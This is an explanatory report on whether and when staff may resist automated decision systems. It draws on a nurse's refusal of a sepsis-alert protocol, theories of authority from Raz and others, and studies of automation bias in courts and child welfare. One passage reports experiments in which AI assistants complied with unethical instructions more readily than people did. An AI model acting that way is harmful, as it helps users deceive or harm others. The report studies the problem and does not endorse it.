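# When staff may refuse, override, leak or subvert the directives of automated decision systems

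## What is an automated directive, and how can staff resist one?

An automated decision system is software that produces a score, classification, recommendation or decision which an institution uses to assist or replace human judgement. Hospitals, benefits agencies, insurers, warehouses and armies run such systems. An output is a directive when the institution expects staff to act on it, whether it reaches them as an order, a recommendation, a target or a default. Staff sometimes resist directives by arguing against them, setting them aside, refusing to carry them out, telling outsiders about them or quietly working around them. People disagree about when such resistance is justified.

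Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case Adam Hart faced as a nurse in the emergency department of St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An ambulance had brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The supervising charge nurse told Hart to put her in a room, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined the woman and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, so a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. He warned the charge nurse, who told him to go ahead because of the alert. Hart refused, and a physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, to raise her blood pressure without adding fluid.

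*As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), an Associated Press report published by Euronews, gives a different account of the treatment. In it, the patient received a slow infusion of fluids, and Hart raised his concern but is not reported to have refused outright. The hospital would not comment on the case. The patient never received the full dose, so its effect is unknown. In both versions, software produced a flag, a protocol attached an instruction to the flag, and a supervisor enforced the instruction against a nurse who had looked at the patient.

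### Forms of directive

The software need not be sophisticated. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which explains the rules for federal departments that automate decisions about people, covers systems built on hand-written rules as well as machine learning, whether they make the decision or only contribute to it. A program that only applies an age limit from a regulation is excluded because it doesn't replace anyone's judgement. The guide's broad scope suits this report because a nurse usually cannot tell whether an alert comes from a neural network or a checklist, and the type of software doesn't change the patient's condition.

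The mildest directive is advice, such as an estimated probability of fraud, a summary of a claimant's file, or a recommendation to approve or deny. The officer reads it and decides. Departing from the advice takes some thought and perhaps a line of explanation.

A default takes effect unless somebody steps in. The Canadian guide includes the arrangement in which the system makes the final decision and an officer reviews it. An officer who does nothing is taken to agree, while one who disagrees must find time to change the decision and put their name to the change. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, therefore makes the default more likely to stand. Requiring staff to respond to a system has a similar effect, even where they keep the decision. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, told Scientific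 American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives, yet hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate each one. The figure is his own estimate, and Kaiser answers that it tests its tools rigorously and leaves decisions with the care team. Even if the care team makes the decisions, Mitchell's colleagues can disagree with an alert only after leaving other patients to evaluate it.

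Targets and ratings can penalise staff who depart from a directive. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports, from research in a dozen countries, that drivers for app-based companies took rides they thought unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and endanger their accounts. These drivers are formally free to refuse, but a refusal can count against their rating even when they have a good reason. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalised workers through a system that cut their access to shifts when they missed work, even if they were sick or on strike.

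In the most automated cases, the system carries out the decision and staff only deliver the result. A clerk explains the letter about a stopped payment, or a support agent reads out the reason code for a closed account. In a survey of platform workers in Texas that Simet and Bacciarelli cite, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those later cleared their names. By then they had already lost access to the app. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) explains that California law now bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline anyone. Employers must also provide human oversight, meaning that named people watch the system and can correct or stop it.

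As systems move from advising staff to carrying out decisions themselves, staff remain just as free to disagree, but their disagreement achieves less and burdens them more. An officer who rejects advice changes the outcome, but a clerk who won't read out a decision the system has already carried out changes nothing for the person on the phone. The clerk can then only try an appeal, a complaint or a disclosure.

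The institution, not the software, determines where an output falls on the line between advice and order. Hart's sepsis flag was only advice on its own, but the protocol and the charge nurse had turned it into an order. A hospital spokesperson described AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" the care team's judgement, which may well be true of the software. But a policy document that leaves the decision to people doesn't tell us much unless we also know what happens to someone who decides against the output.

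### Discretion before software

Staff departed from official rules long before anyone automated them. In 1969 the political scientist Michael Lipsky introduced the term "street-level bureaucracy" for the part of an institution that deals directly with the public, such as police officers, teachers, judges and benefits workers. He argued that these people determine policy in practice more than the officials who write it. A police officer who lets a driver off for going slightly over the limit has in effect raised the limit. *Street–Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) summarises Lipsky's idea of discretion as a decision not to enforce a policy precisely as written, even if that looks like failing at the task, in order to serve the organisation's actual goal. By that account, Hart was serving the hospital's goal when he declined to follow its protocol.

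Alkhatib and Bernstein, both computer scientists, add that software does this badly because a trained model applies the boundary it already has and can adjust only afterwards, if anyone sends a correction. A person who meets an odd case can notice that it is odd and reconsider what the rule is for before deciding. For example, once Facebook had made an exception for breastfeeding in its nudity rules, its moderators had to ask whether a photograph counted if the baby wasn't feeding, or if the child was much older. They argued it out before settling the rule, whereas an automated classifier would remove the picture or leave it up without reconsidering the rule.

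This is a theoretical argument with illustrations, and it describes officials at their most thoughtful. Many people apply rules without reflection, especially at the end of a shift. Discretion can also do harm. Alkhatib and Bernstein note that judges might dismiss cases against white defendants more readily, and that women ask for exceptions less often than men, so a lenient official can end up with a biased policy. Lipsky's idea shows that departing from a directive can be part of doing the job, but not that any particular departure is a good one.

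### Who receives the directive

Like Lipsky's officials with their rules, the nurses, caseworkers and claims handlers who now work with a system's outputs apply them to somebody else. If an output is wrong, the patient or claimant bears most of the harm. The staff member has seen that person and may have information the system lacks. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models work mostly from electronic records, which don't capture how a patient walks or answers questions.

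Warehouse pickers and drivers are in a different position, because the system manages them. The labour-law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) observe in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that employers increasingly use algorithms to allocate tasks, set shifts, assess performance, influence pay and recommend discipline. A worker who resists such a system is defending her own legitimate interests, and the conflict looks more like a labour dispute than a professional's stand on behalf of a client. Outsiders will reasonably ask how far self-interest has affected her judgement of the system.

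Engineers, data scientists and administrators maintain the systems. They never meet the dialysis patient, but they may see error rates across thousands of patients and can change a threshold in an afternoon. Their knowledge makes their disclosures unusually valuable and their covert acts unusually dangerous, since an engineer who secretly alters a setting overrules every nurse and patient the system affects.

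One person can hold more than one of these positions. The magazine of National Nurses United, the largest nursing union in the United States, quotes Deb Quinto Capistrano, a hospital nurse in San Francisco. She teaches patients throughout their stay, but the software that rates how much care they need credits the teaching only when a discharge is under way. She believes the uncredited teaching should have earned her more time and better staffing. When she objects to the software, she is speaking both for her patients and about her own workload, and the two can't be cleanly separated.

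### How common the systems are

The available surveys mostly count staff whom a system manages. The highest figures come from the survey behind *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), published by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. It asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six member countries about 15 kinds of tool that instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firms had at least one, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The OECD attributes the high rates to its broad definition, which counts a program that records working time the same as one that punishes slow work. Across all the countries, only 14% of firms had adopted tools that sanction poor performance. Among managers who use such tools, 28% complained that it was unclear who was accountable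 for a wrong decision.

Employees report much less use of these tools. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), from the EU agency that studies working conditions, draws on a 2024 survey in which 19% of EU employees said a computer program monitored their performance, 18% that one allocated their tasks and 10% that one determined their working hours. Part of the gap arises because a firm counts as an adopter even if it uses one tool on only some of its staff. But results also vary between employee surveys. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025), based on more than 70,000 workers, found that 24% had their schedules set automatically, over twice Eurofound's figure for working hours. The two surveys asked different questions, and both figures are only approximate.

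The newest figures come from a Eurobarometer poll that the Commission published on 14 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*, 42% of the small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies surveyed use AI or algorithmic management, most of them in a limited and experimental way. That total includes customer service, the most common use. Of the companies using these tools, 36% monitor performance and productivity with them. Yet 49% of companies said they do not trust such systems for decisions about staff. Reports of the poll disagree on how much is fully automated. The Brussels Times gives 2% as the share of decisions that are fully automated, while Calea Europeană's *Eurobarometru* gives it as the share of companies with fully automated systems and reports that 90% say people decide. Both versions rely on companies' own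 answers, and St. Rose would presumably also have said that people decide.

None of these figures counts the staff in Hart's position, who apply outputs to patients or claimants.

### The range of responses

Hart's emergency room illustrates most of what staff can do. Raising a concern means telling someone with power over the matter that the output looks wrong while the directive still stands, as Hart did with the charge nurse. Staff can also raise concerns collectively and in advance. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative at UC Davis Health in California, used a right in the union's contract to request a formal discussion before the hospital introduced a chest-worn monitor called BioButton. The hospital dropped the device after about a year, but said this was because the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.

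Staff override a system when they use authority the institution has given them to set aside its output in a particular case. The physician who ordered different treatment overrode the directive, while Hart, who openly declined to carry it out, refused it. A refusal may or may not be authorised, and the same clinical judgement may count as an override from a doctor and as insubordination from a nurse.

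Disclosure means giving information about the system to someone who can act on it, such as a regulator, a union or a reporter. Denash Forbes, a nurse at Mount Sinai in New York, testified before the City Council that nurses must still check the work of Sofiya, an AI agent that phones patients ahead of heart procedures. A disclosure outside the authorised channels is a leak. Leakers often hide their names while making their information as public as they can.

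In covert subversion, a person appears to comply with a directive while keeping it from being carried out. A nurse in Hart's place could have recorded the fluids as running and left the line clamped. The patient might have been just as safe, but the hospital's records would have shown a sepsis protocol working as intended, and the next doctor to read the chart would have thought the patient was getting fluids.

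Resistance is the general word for override despite pressure, refusal, disclosure and covert subversion. Resignation doesn't defy anyone's authority, since people may normally leave a job, and they can do so as openly as they choose. It also leaves the directive to whoever works the next shift.

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the best-known vocabulary for such choices in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Customers and members of a declining organisation can leave (exit) or stay and press for change (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that delays exit and so gives voice time to work. Raising a concern, open refusal and most disclosure are forms of voice, and resignation is exit. The scheme adds little for override, because the person is using the institution's own procedures. Covert subversion fits the scheme badly, because the subverter stays, as loyal members do, but tells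 the institution nothing.

Hirschman also saw that easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first. On a hospital ward, those may be the nurses who check for a catheter. Leaving also solves less for a nurse than for a customer, because her patients stay behind.

### Permissible, lawful and wise

Arguments about these responses often fail to separate whether resistance is morally permissible, lawful or wise. Moral permissibility depends on the expected harm, how good the person's reasons are, any authority the directive has, and complicity, which is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that other people or a system carry out. Lawfulness depends on the contract, the professional licence and local statutes. Whether resistance is wise depends on its consequences, including whether it will protect anyone, what its downsides are, and whether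 something less drastic would be enough.

Hart's refusal looks permissible on the facts he reported, but whether it was wise depended a good deal on a physician being within earshot. The patient still had dangerously low blood pressure, and refusal alone would have left her untreated. On a night shift with no doctor free, a nurse with the same reasons might have done better to start a small volume of fluid and keep calling for a doctor.

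The answers differ in other cases too. A driver does nothing wrong by declining an unsafe ride, but may still lose the account and the income from it. A nurse who falsifies a chart to protect a patient may have a moral case, but she has probably broken the conditions of her licence. Euronews reports that National Nurses United has helped to organise more than 20 demonstrations at which nurses demanded a say in how hospitals use AI and protection from discipline when they disregard automated advice. The second demand concerns retaliation, meaning dismissal, discipline or other adverse treatment because of a refusal, override or disclosure. The nurses already believe it can be right to disregard bad advice, and they want to be able to do so safely. Such protection would make it easier for a nurse to act on her judgement of a patient, though she could still be mistaken.

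## Do staff owe obedience to a directive that no person issued?

Nurses who ask for protection when they disregard automated advice still accept that they must usually follow their hospital's instructions. That duty developed between people, and a human superior can hear an objection and change her mind. Whether staff owe the same obedience to a directive from software depends on why they owe it to anyone.

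### Why staff follow instructions

People who take a job agree to follow lawful and reasonable instructions about how to do it, before they know what most of those instructions will be. *Artificial Intelligence In The Workplace* (2026), by the offshore law firm Appleby, applies this principle to AI under Bermudian law. An insurer can normally require its underwriters to use AI-assisted risk analysis, because employees have no unrestricted right to choose their own tools. Thinking the system is inefficient does not justify refusing to use it. The employer's position weakens if the change fundamentally alters the role or adds duties outside the contract.

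Appleby's lawyers were writing about people who object to using AI at all. A nurse who uses the system and finds it wrong has a different complaint, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) has a more useful example for her. It describes a manager whose authority extends only to specifying employees' duties. If he tells an employee to do a task one way, she should disregard the possibility that another way would be more efficient. But the danger or immorality of the task may lie outside his authority, in which case it remains a reason not to do the task.

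Democracy gives public servants a further reason to obey. Citizens disagree about who should receive benefits, and voting settles the matter while giving each of them an equal say. A caseworker who applies her own idea of who deserves help takes a larger say than anyone else has. Bell (2021) writes in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* that AI could in theory reduce the inconsistency and departures from policy that result from low-level officials' discretion. But the democratic argument supports obedience to the law, and a system can depart from the law as easily as an official can. If a contractor sets a threshold that cuts off people whom the statute entitles to payment, a caseworker who follows it goes against what the voters decided.

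In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) go further, arguing that public algorithmic systems need lawful authorisation through representative institutions and that individuals have a constitutional right to resist systems that impose an orthodoxy on them. This is a proposal, based on early modern Protestant political thought, for how Americans should understand their constitution. It concerns the people a system governs more than the staff who operate it.

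Instructions also let people work together. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that the ability to coordinate people was a major source of political authority, perhaps the main one. Instructions on a ward can have authority for the same reason. When nurses follow a sepsis protocol, the laboratory and the pharmacy can plan around what the nurses will do next. Coordination doesn't require anyone to have thought about the particular case. A driver ought to stop at a red light because other drivers are relying on her to, even though nobody decided that it should turn red as she approached. So staff can't dismiss a directive merely because a machine generated it.

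### Raz's test

Raz's general theory of authority, which he called the service conception, holds that an authority is legitimate only if it serves the people it directs. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, describes it as the most prominent and influential account of legitimate authority.

The theory starts with the reasons a person has before anyone gives an order. Hart, the emergency nurse, already had reason to keep his patient alive and to avoid treatment that would harm her. A directive should rest on those same reasons, a requirement Raz called the dependence thesis. Under his normal justification thesis, a directive binds people if they are likely to act better on their reasons by following it than by working out for themselves what those reasons require. Raz made an exception, the independence condition, for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding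 well, such as choosing friends.

If a directive meets these conditions, it pre-empts the reasons it rests on. The person shouldn't weigh the directive alongside those reasons, because the directive already reflects them, and weighing them again would bring back the less reliable judgement it was meant to replace. This kind of authority varies by person and subject. A sepsis system might bind a newly qualified nurse but not a kidney specialist, and might bind the nurse about when to test for infection but not about how much fluid a dialysis patient can tolerate.

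A system can be more accurate than a nurse on average and still be wrong in a case where she can see the error. Suppose it is right in 90 cases out of 100 and she is right in 80. If she overrides it every time she disagrees, she makes the same decisions she would have made without it, with 20 errors instead of 10. If she overrides it only when she finds a specific fact that the system lacked, and she is right in three of four such cases, she corrects three of its errors and adds one of her own, leaving eight. The system's better average is a good reason for her to distrust her general impressions, but it is very weak evidence about the four cases where she found such a fact.

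Raz reached a similar result by distinguishing clear mistakes from large ones. His example in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) is adding up a long column of numbers. The total might be wrong by thousands, and nobody could tell without redoing the sum. But if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that it is wrong, even if it is only slightly out. Someone who corrects only clear mistakes doesn't have to redo every sum, so they keep most of the benefit of relying on the authority. Giving a lot of fluid to a patient with a dialysis catheter is a clear mistake in this sense. If the nurse only has a feeling that the patient doesn't look septic, the nurse would have to redo the assessment to tell whether the directive is wrong.

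Critics of Raz, including the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, object that it can't be rational to ignore the facts of a case just because a rule exists. Raz's reply depends on people being able to recognise clear cases without deliberating about every one, but people can feel certain and be wrong. How often staff are right when they overrule a system is an empirical question.

Philosophers also distinguish an authority on what to believe from an authority on what to do. A sepsis alert is at most an authority on what to believe. It gives staff a reason to believe that the patient has an infection, and Hart's objection was not about whether the patient had one. The patient could well have had sepsis and still have been the wrong person to give a large volume of fluid. An accurate prediction therefore only partly supports the instruction attached to it.

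Even a very accurate system may not create a duty to follow its directives. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that the fact that you would do better by following someone is the wrong kind of reason to think she has authority. In his best-known example, a client would probably make more money by following his financial adviser's instructions, but he doesn't wrong her if he ignores them, and she has no standing to demand that he comply. Raz replied that someone can have a duty to follow a directive without owing it to whoever issued it. This reply fits the workplace quite well. A nurse who carelessly ignores a reliable alert wrongs her patient and lets down her employer, though she can't wrong the software.

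Raz added that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, since otherwise their obedience improves their conduct only by luck. Placani criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, and Kirby finds that parts of Raz's work support it while other parts don't. If the condition holds, it is a serious problem for systems whose performance staff can't check. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar suggests a way to meet it. In medicine, researchers can measure a system's accuracy with statistical studies and randomised trials, so people can sometimes accept an opaque system on its record. This is often impossible in pre-trial detention, because if a judge keeps a defendant in custody on an algorithm's prediction that he will be rearrested, nobody finds out whether he would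 have been rearrested if released. So a hospital can earn deference by showing nurses how a system performs on the hospital's own patients, but a court may have no comparable evidence to show a judge.

### Whose order is it?

Many managers would say that an automated directive is simply the employer's order, delivered by software. A hospital, for example, chooses the system and tells nurses to act on it. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) describes a case that supports this view. In 2023 the 35-member city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, adopted a law that ChatGPT had drafted from a 49-word prompt. The councillor who wrote the prompt kept this quiet until afterwards because he thought his colleagues would otherwise never have put the proposal to a vote. The council had adopted the text even though no member had composed it. The same year, a Massachusetts state senator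 used ChatGPT to help draft a bill and inserted a clause attributing any errors to its human authors. By this reasoning, staff owe an automated directive the same obedience they owe their employer's other orders, and the employer can't disown the directive.

Others think that an order is not binding if nobody has considered it. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz described the problem as how to justify "subjecting one's will to that of another", and a sepsis model has no will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher David Enoch holds that someone who exercises authority must intend to give another person a reason to act and intend her to recognise that intention. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) suggests that authority may also require moral responsibility, without which an AI system's orders might have no more moral force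 than those of a small child bossing older siblings about.

Defenders of the employer's-order view can reply that when managers adopted the system, they intended staff to act on its outputs. Rabanos and Spaić would go further, since they argue that law can arise without any intention. But they are asking what counts as law, and people can have good reason to disobey a valid law in a particular case.

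The managers presumably meant patients with sepsis to receive fluids, and had given no thought to a woman with failing kidneys. The people who write a printed protocol haven't thought about her either, but managers can read a printed rule and see roughly which cases it covers. If they adopt a model trained on data, they may be approving outputs that nobody at the hospital could predict.

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) uses the title term for automated systems used to exercise power over people. He argues that if the people who design or deploy a system control it effectively, it is their tool and the power is theirs. If it learns its own rules and works at a speed and scale beyond their control, the system itself may be exercising power. Lazar thinks such a system is very unlikely to be a justified authority. Most systems in hospitals and benefits agencies probably fall somewhere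 in between, since managers can switch them off but can't readily explain why they flagged one patient and not another.

The employer's-order view is right that staff owe obedience to the people who employ them, even when software issues the directive. But its opponents correctly point out that such a directive can lack part of the usual reason to defer to a superior, which is that she has considered the matter or will consider it when someone objects. If no one has considered an order and no one will reconsider it, staff still have reason to follow it for the sake of coordination, but not out of deference to a superior's judgement.

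Having a person relay a directive doesn't always restore that support. The charge nurse had the authority to give Hart his order, but by his account she passed on the output without adding her own judgement. European data-protection regulators have warned organisations against "fabricating human involvement", in guidance reproduced in *Should we ban automated decisions?* (Adams-Prassl, 2025). Under that guidance, oversight counts only if the reviewer considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's highest court later ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. These rules protect the person the decision affects and give staff no right to refuse, but staff can reasonably use them to judge whether a superior has decided anything.

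### Rule by nobody

In *On Violence* (1970), the political theorist Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" and thought it could be more tyrannical than rule by a tyrant, because no one is left to answer for what happens. She was describing offices full of people, each with a limited task, but automation can remove even the clerk who might have listened. In *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, Anastasopoulos draws on cases of automated eligibility and sanctions to argue that tools built on statistical regularities can obscure responsibility and mishandle unusual claimants.

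In *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, Vredenburgh (2023) objects to treating automated decision systems as neutral instruments. She compares them to Lipsky's street-level bureaucrats and argues that they often behave like indifferent ones. A human agency usually has a mix of indifferent, strict and sympathetic officials. If one system handles every case, that mix can disappear, and the agency's moral dispositions become too uniform. A claimant who is treated indifferently can then no longer hope that a different official will be more sympathetic.

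Bell's point about inconsistency counts against some of this. Claimants have no right to a sympathetic clerk, and it is unfair if the outcome depends on which desk they reach. The better argument for keeping some variation is that it can reveal mistakes. If an output is wrong and every official applies it, every dialysis patient gets the same wrong treatment and nobody has a different result to compare it with. Staff supply that comparison when they depart from the system because of a fact about the case, but departing from it because they like the claimant only brings back the old unfairness.

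An institution can avoid rule by nobody if it chooses. Schmitz and Bryson argue that bureaucracies can adopt AI in ways that increase their own legitimacy, though they don't think this happens automatically. They see the habit of ascribing agency to the systems as a threat. An official who believes the software makes the decisions will stop looking for the colleague who configured it.

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) borrows Lazar's distinction between who holds power, how they use it and for what ends, which helps to locate what has gone wrong in a given case. A benefits agency may be the right body to look for fraud, and may have a proper aim in doing so, but still go about it badly by giving claimants no notice and no way to contest a score. A caseworker can object to the method without denying that the agency is entitled to investigate.

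### Who answers for the outcome

When several people contribute to a harm, it is hard to say who is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on public officials. In Hart's hospital, those people would include whoever built the software, bought it, set the alert threshold and wrote the protocol, as well as the charge nurse and Hart himself. Thompson wanted to hold each official responsible for his or her own contribution, taking account of what the official knew and was free to do. He rejected the idea that the person at the top should automatically take all the blame or that everyone should share it equally.

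By that standard, "the system decided" is a weak excuse, because it leaves out the people who chose the system and told staff to follow it, as well as the speaker, who carried out the result. Adding that someone else would have done it doesn't help, since the speaker did it. Ignorance and compulsion are better excuses. A nurse who had no way to know about the kidney disease would bear little blame for giving the fluids, but a nurse who had seen the catheter could not claim ignorance. Arendt took a stricter view in a 1964 essay on responsibility under dictatorship, arguing that adults who obey are giving their support. Her view is harsh on someone who needs the wage, but it does rule out the idea that obedience transfers all responsibility to superiors.

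Blame can also fall on the people closest to a system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. They absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator light led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it had stuck open. Much of the blame fell on the operators. Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and abruptly handed control to the pilots, who made errors in conditions that other people had designed.

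Staff who work with automated directives can be blamed whether they follow them or override them. If they follow a bad output, managers can say that the final decision was theirs, and if they override a good one, they can be identified from the record. Adams-Prassl notes that human intervention can be counterproductive. One reason to be wary of it is that an employer may value the human reviewer mainly as someone to blame. Thompson's principle suggests that an institution that holds a nurse responsible for the outcome has to let her use her judgement. If it wants her to follow the output regardless, the people who made that rule should answer for the results.

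### When the presumption holds

A presumption of obedience means that staff should follow a directive without first checking that it is right, and should depart from it only for a reason they can state. The employment contract is enough to create this presumption for most instructions about methods, timing and the division of work. A warehouse picker should normally collect items in the order on her screen even if she knows a shorter route, because the route is her employer's to choose and other people's work may depend on it.

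Directives that decide what happens to a patient or claimant need stronger justification, because the person harmed by an error never agreed to the employer's methods. Staff should follow them by default if the institution has taken responsibility for that particular use of the system, can show how well it performs on similar cases, and has someone within reach who can change the result. An alert that the hospital has tested on its own patients, with a doctor on call, would meet these conditions. If an agency has never measured a fraud score's error rate, a caseworker should treat the score only as a tip to check.

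A specific fact that the system missed, such as the catheter, can defeat the presumption. So can illegality or serious danger, however accurate the system is, because an employer can't require either. The presumption also weakens if a member of staff raises a relevant fact and the person in charge only repeats the output, since staff then have no reason to think anyone has considered that fact. A hunch or a general dislike of AI isn't enough to defeat the presumption.

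Someone who has defeated the presumption still has to decide what to do, and openly refusing needs its own justification. The presumption may also be defeated for only part of a directive. The catheter gave Hart a reason not to give the woman fluids, but no reason to refuse to find her a room or take her vital signs.

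## Do staff notice when a system is wrong, and are they right to overrule it?

A nurse who departs from a directive because of a specific fact is relying on her ability to tell when software is wrong. Some researchers test that ability by giving people advice that other evidence contradicts and counting how many follow it. Others use the records of a court, an agency or a company to check how overrides turned out. Most of this research dates from before 2025 and concerns simple scoring tools, not systems that write out reasons. The experiments suggest that people overrule software quite readily, and the records suggest they are often wrong to do so.

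### How readily people defer

Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, when they act on a wrong output. Psychologists have documented the bias mainly in aviation and healthcare, where people work every day with automation that is usually right.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to automated advice, extends to government. They asked people in the Netherlands to act as members of a school board that had to dismiss one of three new teachers. Each teacher had a written appraisal from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the score and others that consultants had. They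 told everyone that the score was 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst appraisal, so anyone who dismissed her had followed the score against the written evidence.

Few people followed either the algorithm or the consultants. In the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, 11.5% followed the algorithm and 11.9% followed the consultants. In the second, with 904, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the third, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, they were 4.8% and 8.6%.

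The civil servants answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. When asked for an example of an algorithm in government, a third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between the algorithm and the consultants was not statistically significant. The scandal therefore probably explains the civil servants' extra distrust of the algorithm better than a general dislike of software does.

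These experiments found little blind deference, but they may understate it because their design made the conflict hard to miss. The score and the appraisal sat side by side in one table, and participants had one decision to make. A caseworker on her fortieth file has to look for the evidence that contradicts a score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect deference to grow as officials get used to systems that perform well. The results also don't show that participants were right to ignore the score. The teachers were fictional, so there was no correct answer, and a board that believed the 95% figure might have done better to follow it.

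People's decisions to overrule a system may depend on the ethnicity of the person it assessed. In the second experiment, some participants saw a lowest-scoring teacher with a Moroccan surname. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score against her, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch surname. The difference is only borderline significant, and the civil servants showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because of the scandal. But Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also cite research in which Kentucky judges were more likely to accept low risk scores for white defendants and override similar scores for Black defendants.

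Refusing a wrongful instruction is different from noticing a wrong score. Four online experiments, with 1,701 participants in total, tested whether people resist such instructions more when they come from software. In the first three, participants played a personnel officer deciding how much to cut the pay of an employee earning $38,500. After they proposed a figure, a supervisor told them to cut her pay by $4,151 because, as a single parent, she would probably miss more work. The supervisor was human for some participants and an AI program for others. In the first experiment, participants moved 24% of the way from their own figure to the supervisor's when the supervisor was an AI, and 31% when it was human. In the last, participants believed they were setting a real person's bonus, and they moved 29% of the way for the AI and 40% for the human.

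So people resisted the AI slightly more, but on average they still moved about a quarter of the way towards its discriminatory figure. An AI with a human voice that was described as having emotions got no more compliance than a robotic one. A human supervisor described as lacking empathy and foresight got about as little compliance as the AI. The participants were online workers paid about a dollar, with no real job to lose, so employees with a real supervisor might comply more.

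AI systems seem less likely than people to refuse unethical instructions. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) reports 13 experiments with over 8,000 participants. AI followed such instructions more often than humans did, and people behaved less honestly when they delegated tasks to AI. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer ones have since replaced, so the size of the gap may have changed. If it persists, an institution that replaces staff with software loses some of the people who would have objected.

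Staff may also follow an output without believing it. Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that the judges' decisions changed although the predictions of risk hadn't. The judges learned nothing new about the defendants, but the recommendations may have given them some protection from blame if a released defendant went on to commit a crime.

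Fear of blame can also lead judges to follow harsher recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't show that staff have checked the outputs and found them sound.

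### A fault in the child-welfare scores

A technical fault at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created an accidental test of whether staff catch real errors. In August 2016 the county gave its call workers a tool that scored each reported family from 1 to 20, using the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home or reported again. The workers decided whether to send an investigator, but if the predicted risk of removal scored 18 or more, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. The county later discovered that the fault had corrupted some of the tool's inputs, for example by entering zeros in place of a family's history. Most of the resulting scores were close to the right ones, but some were far off.

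In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the workers' decisions across 11,802 referrals. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent investigators to almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but to around 30% of the others. The workers seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the underscored families they picked for investigation went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that band.

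Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of families with a mandatory label and 57% of those who had the label by mistake. Below the top band, they treated families with inflated scores much like those with correct ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly low. Staff may therefore be better at catching errors in one direction than in the other.

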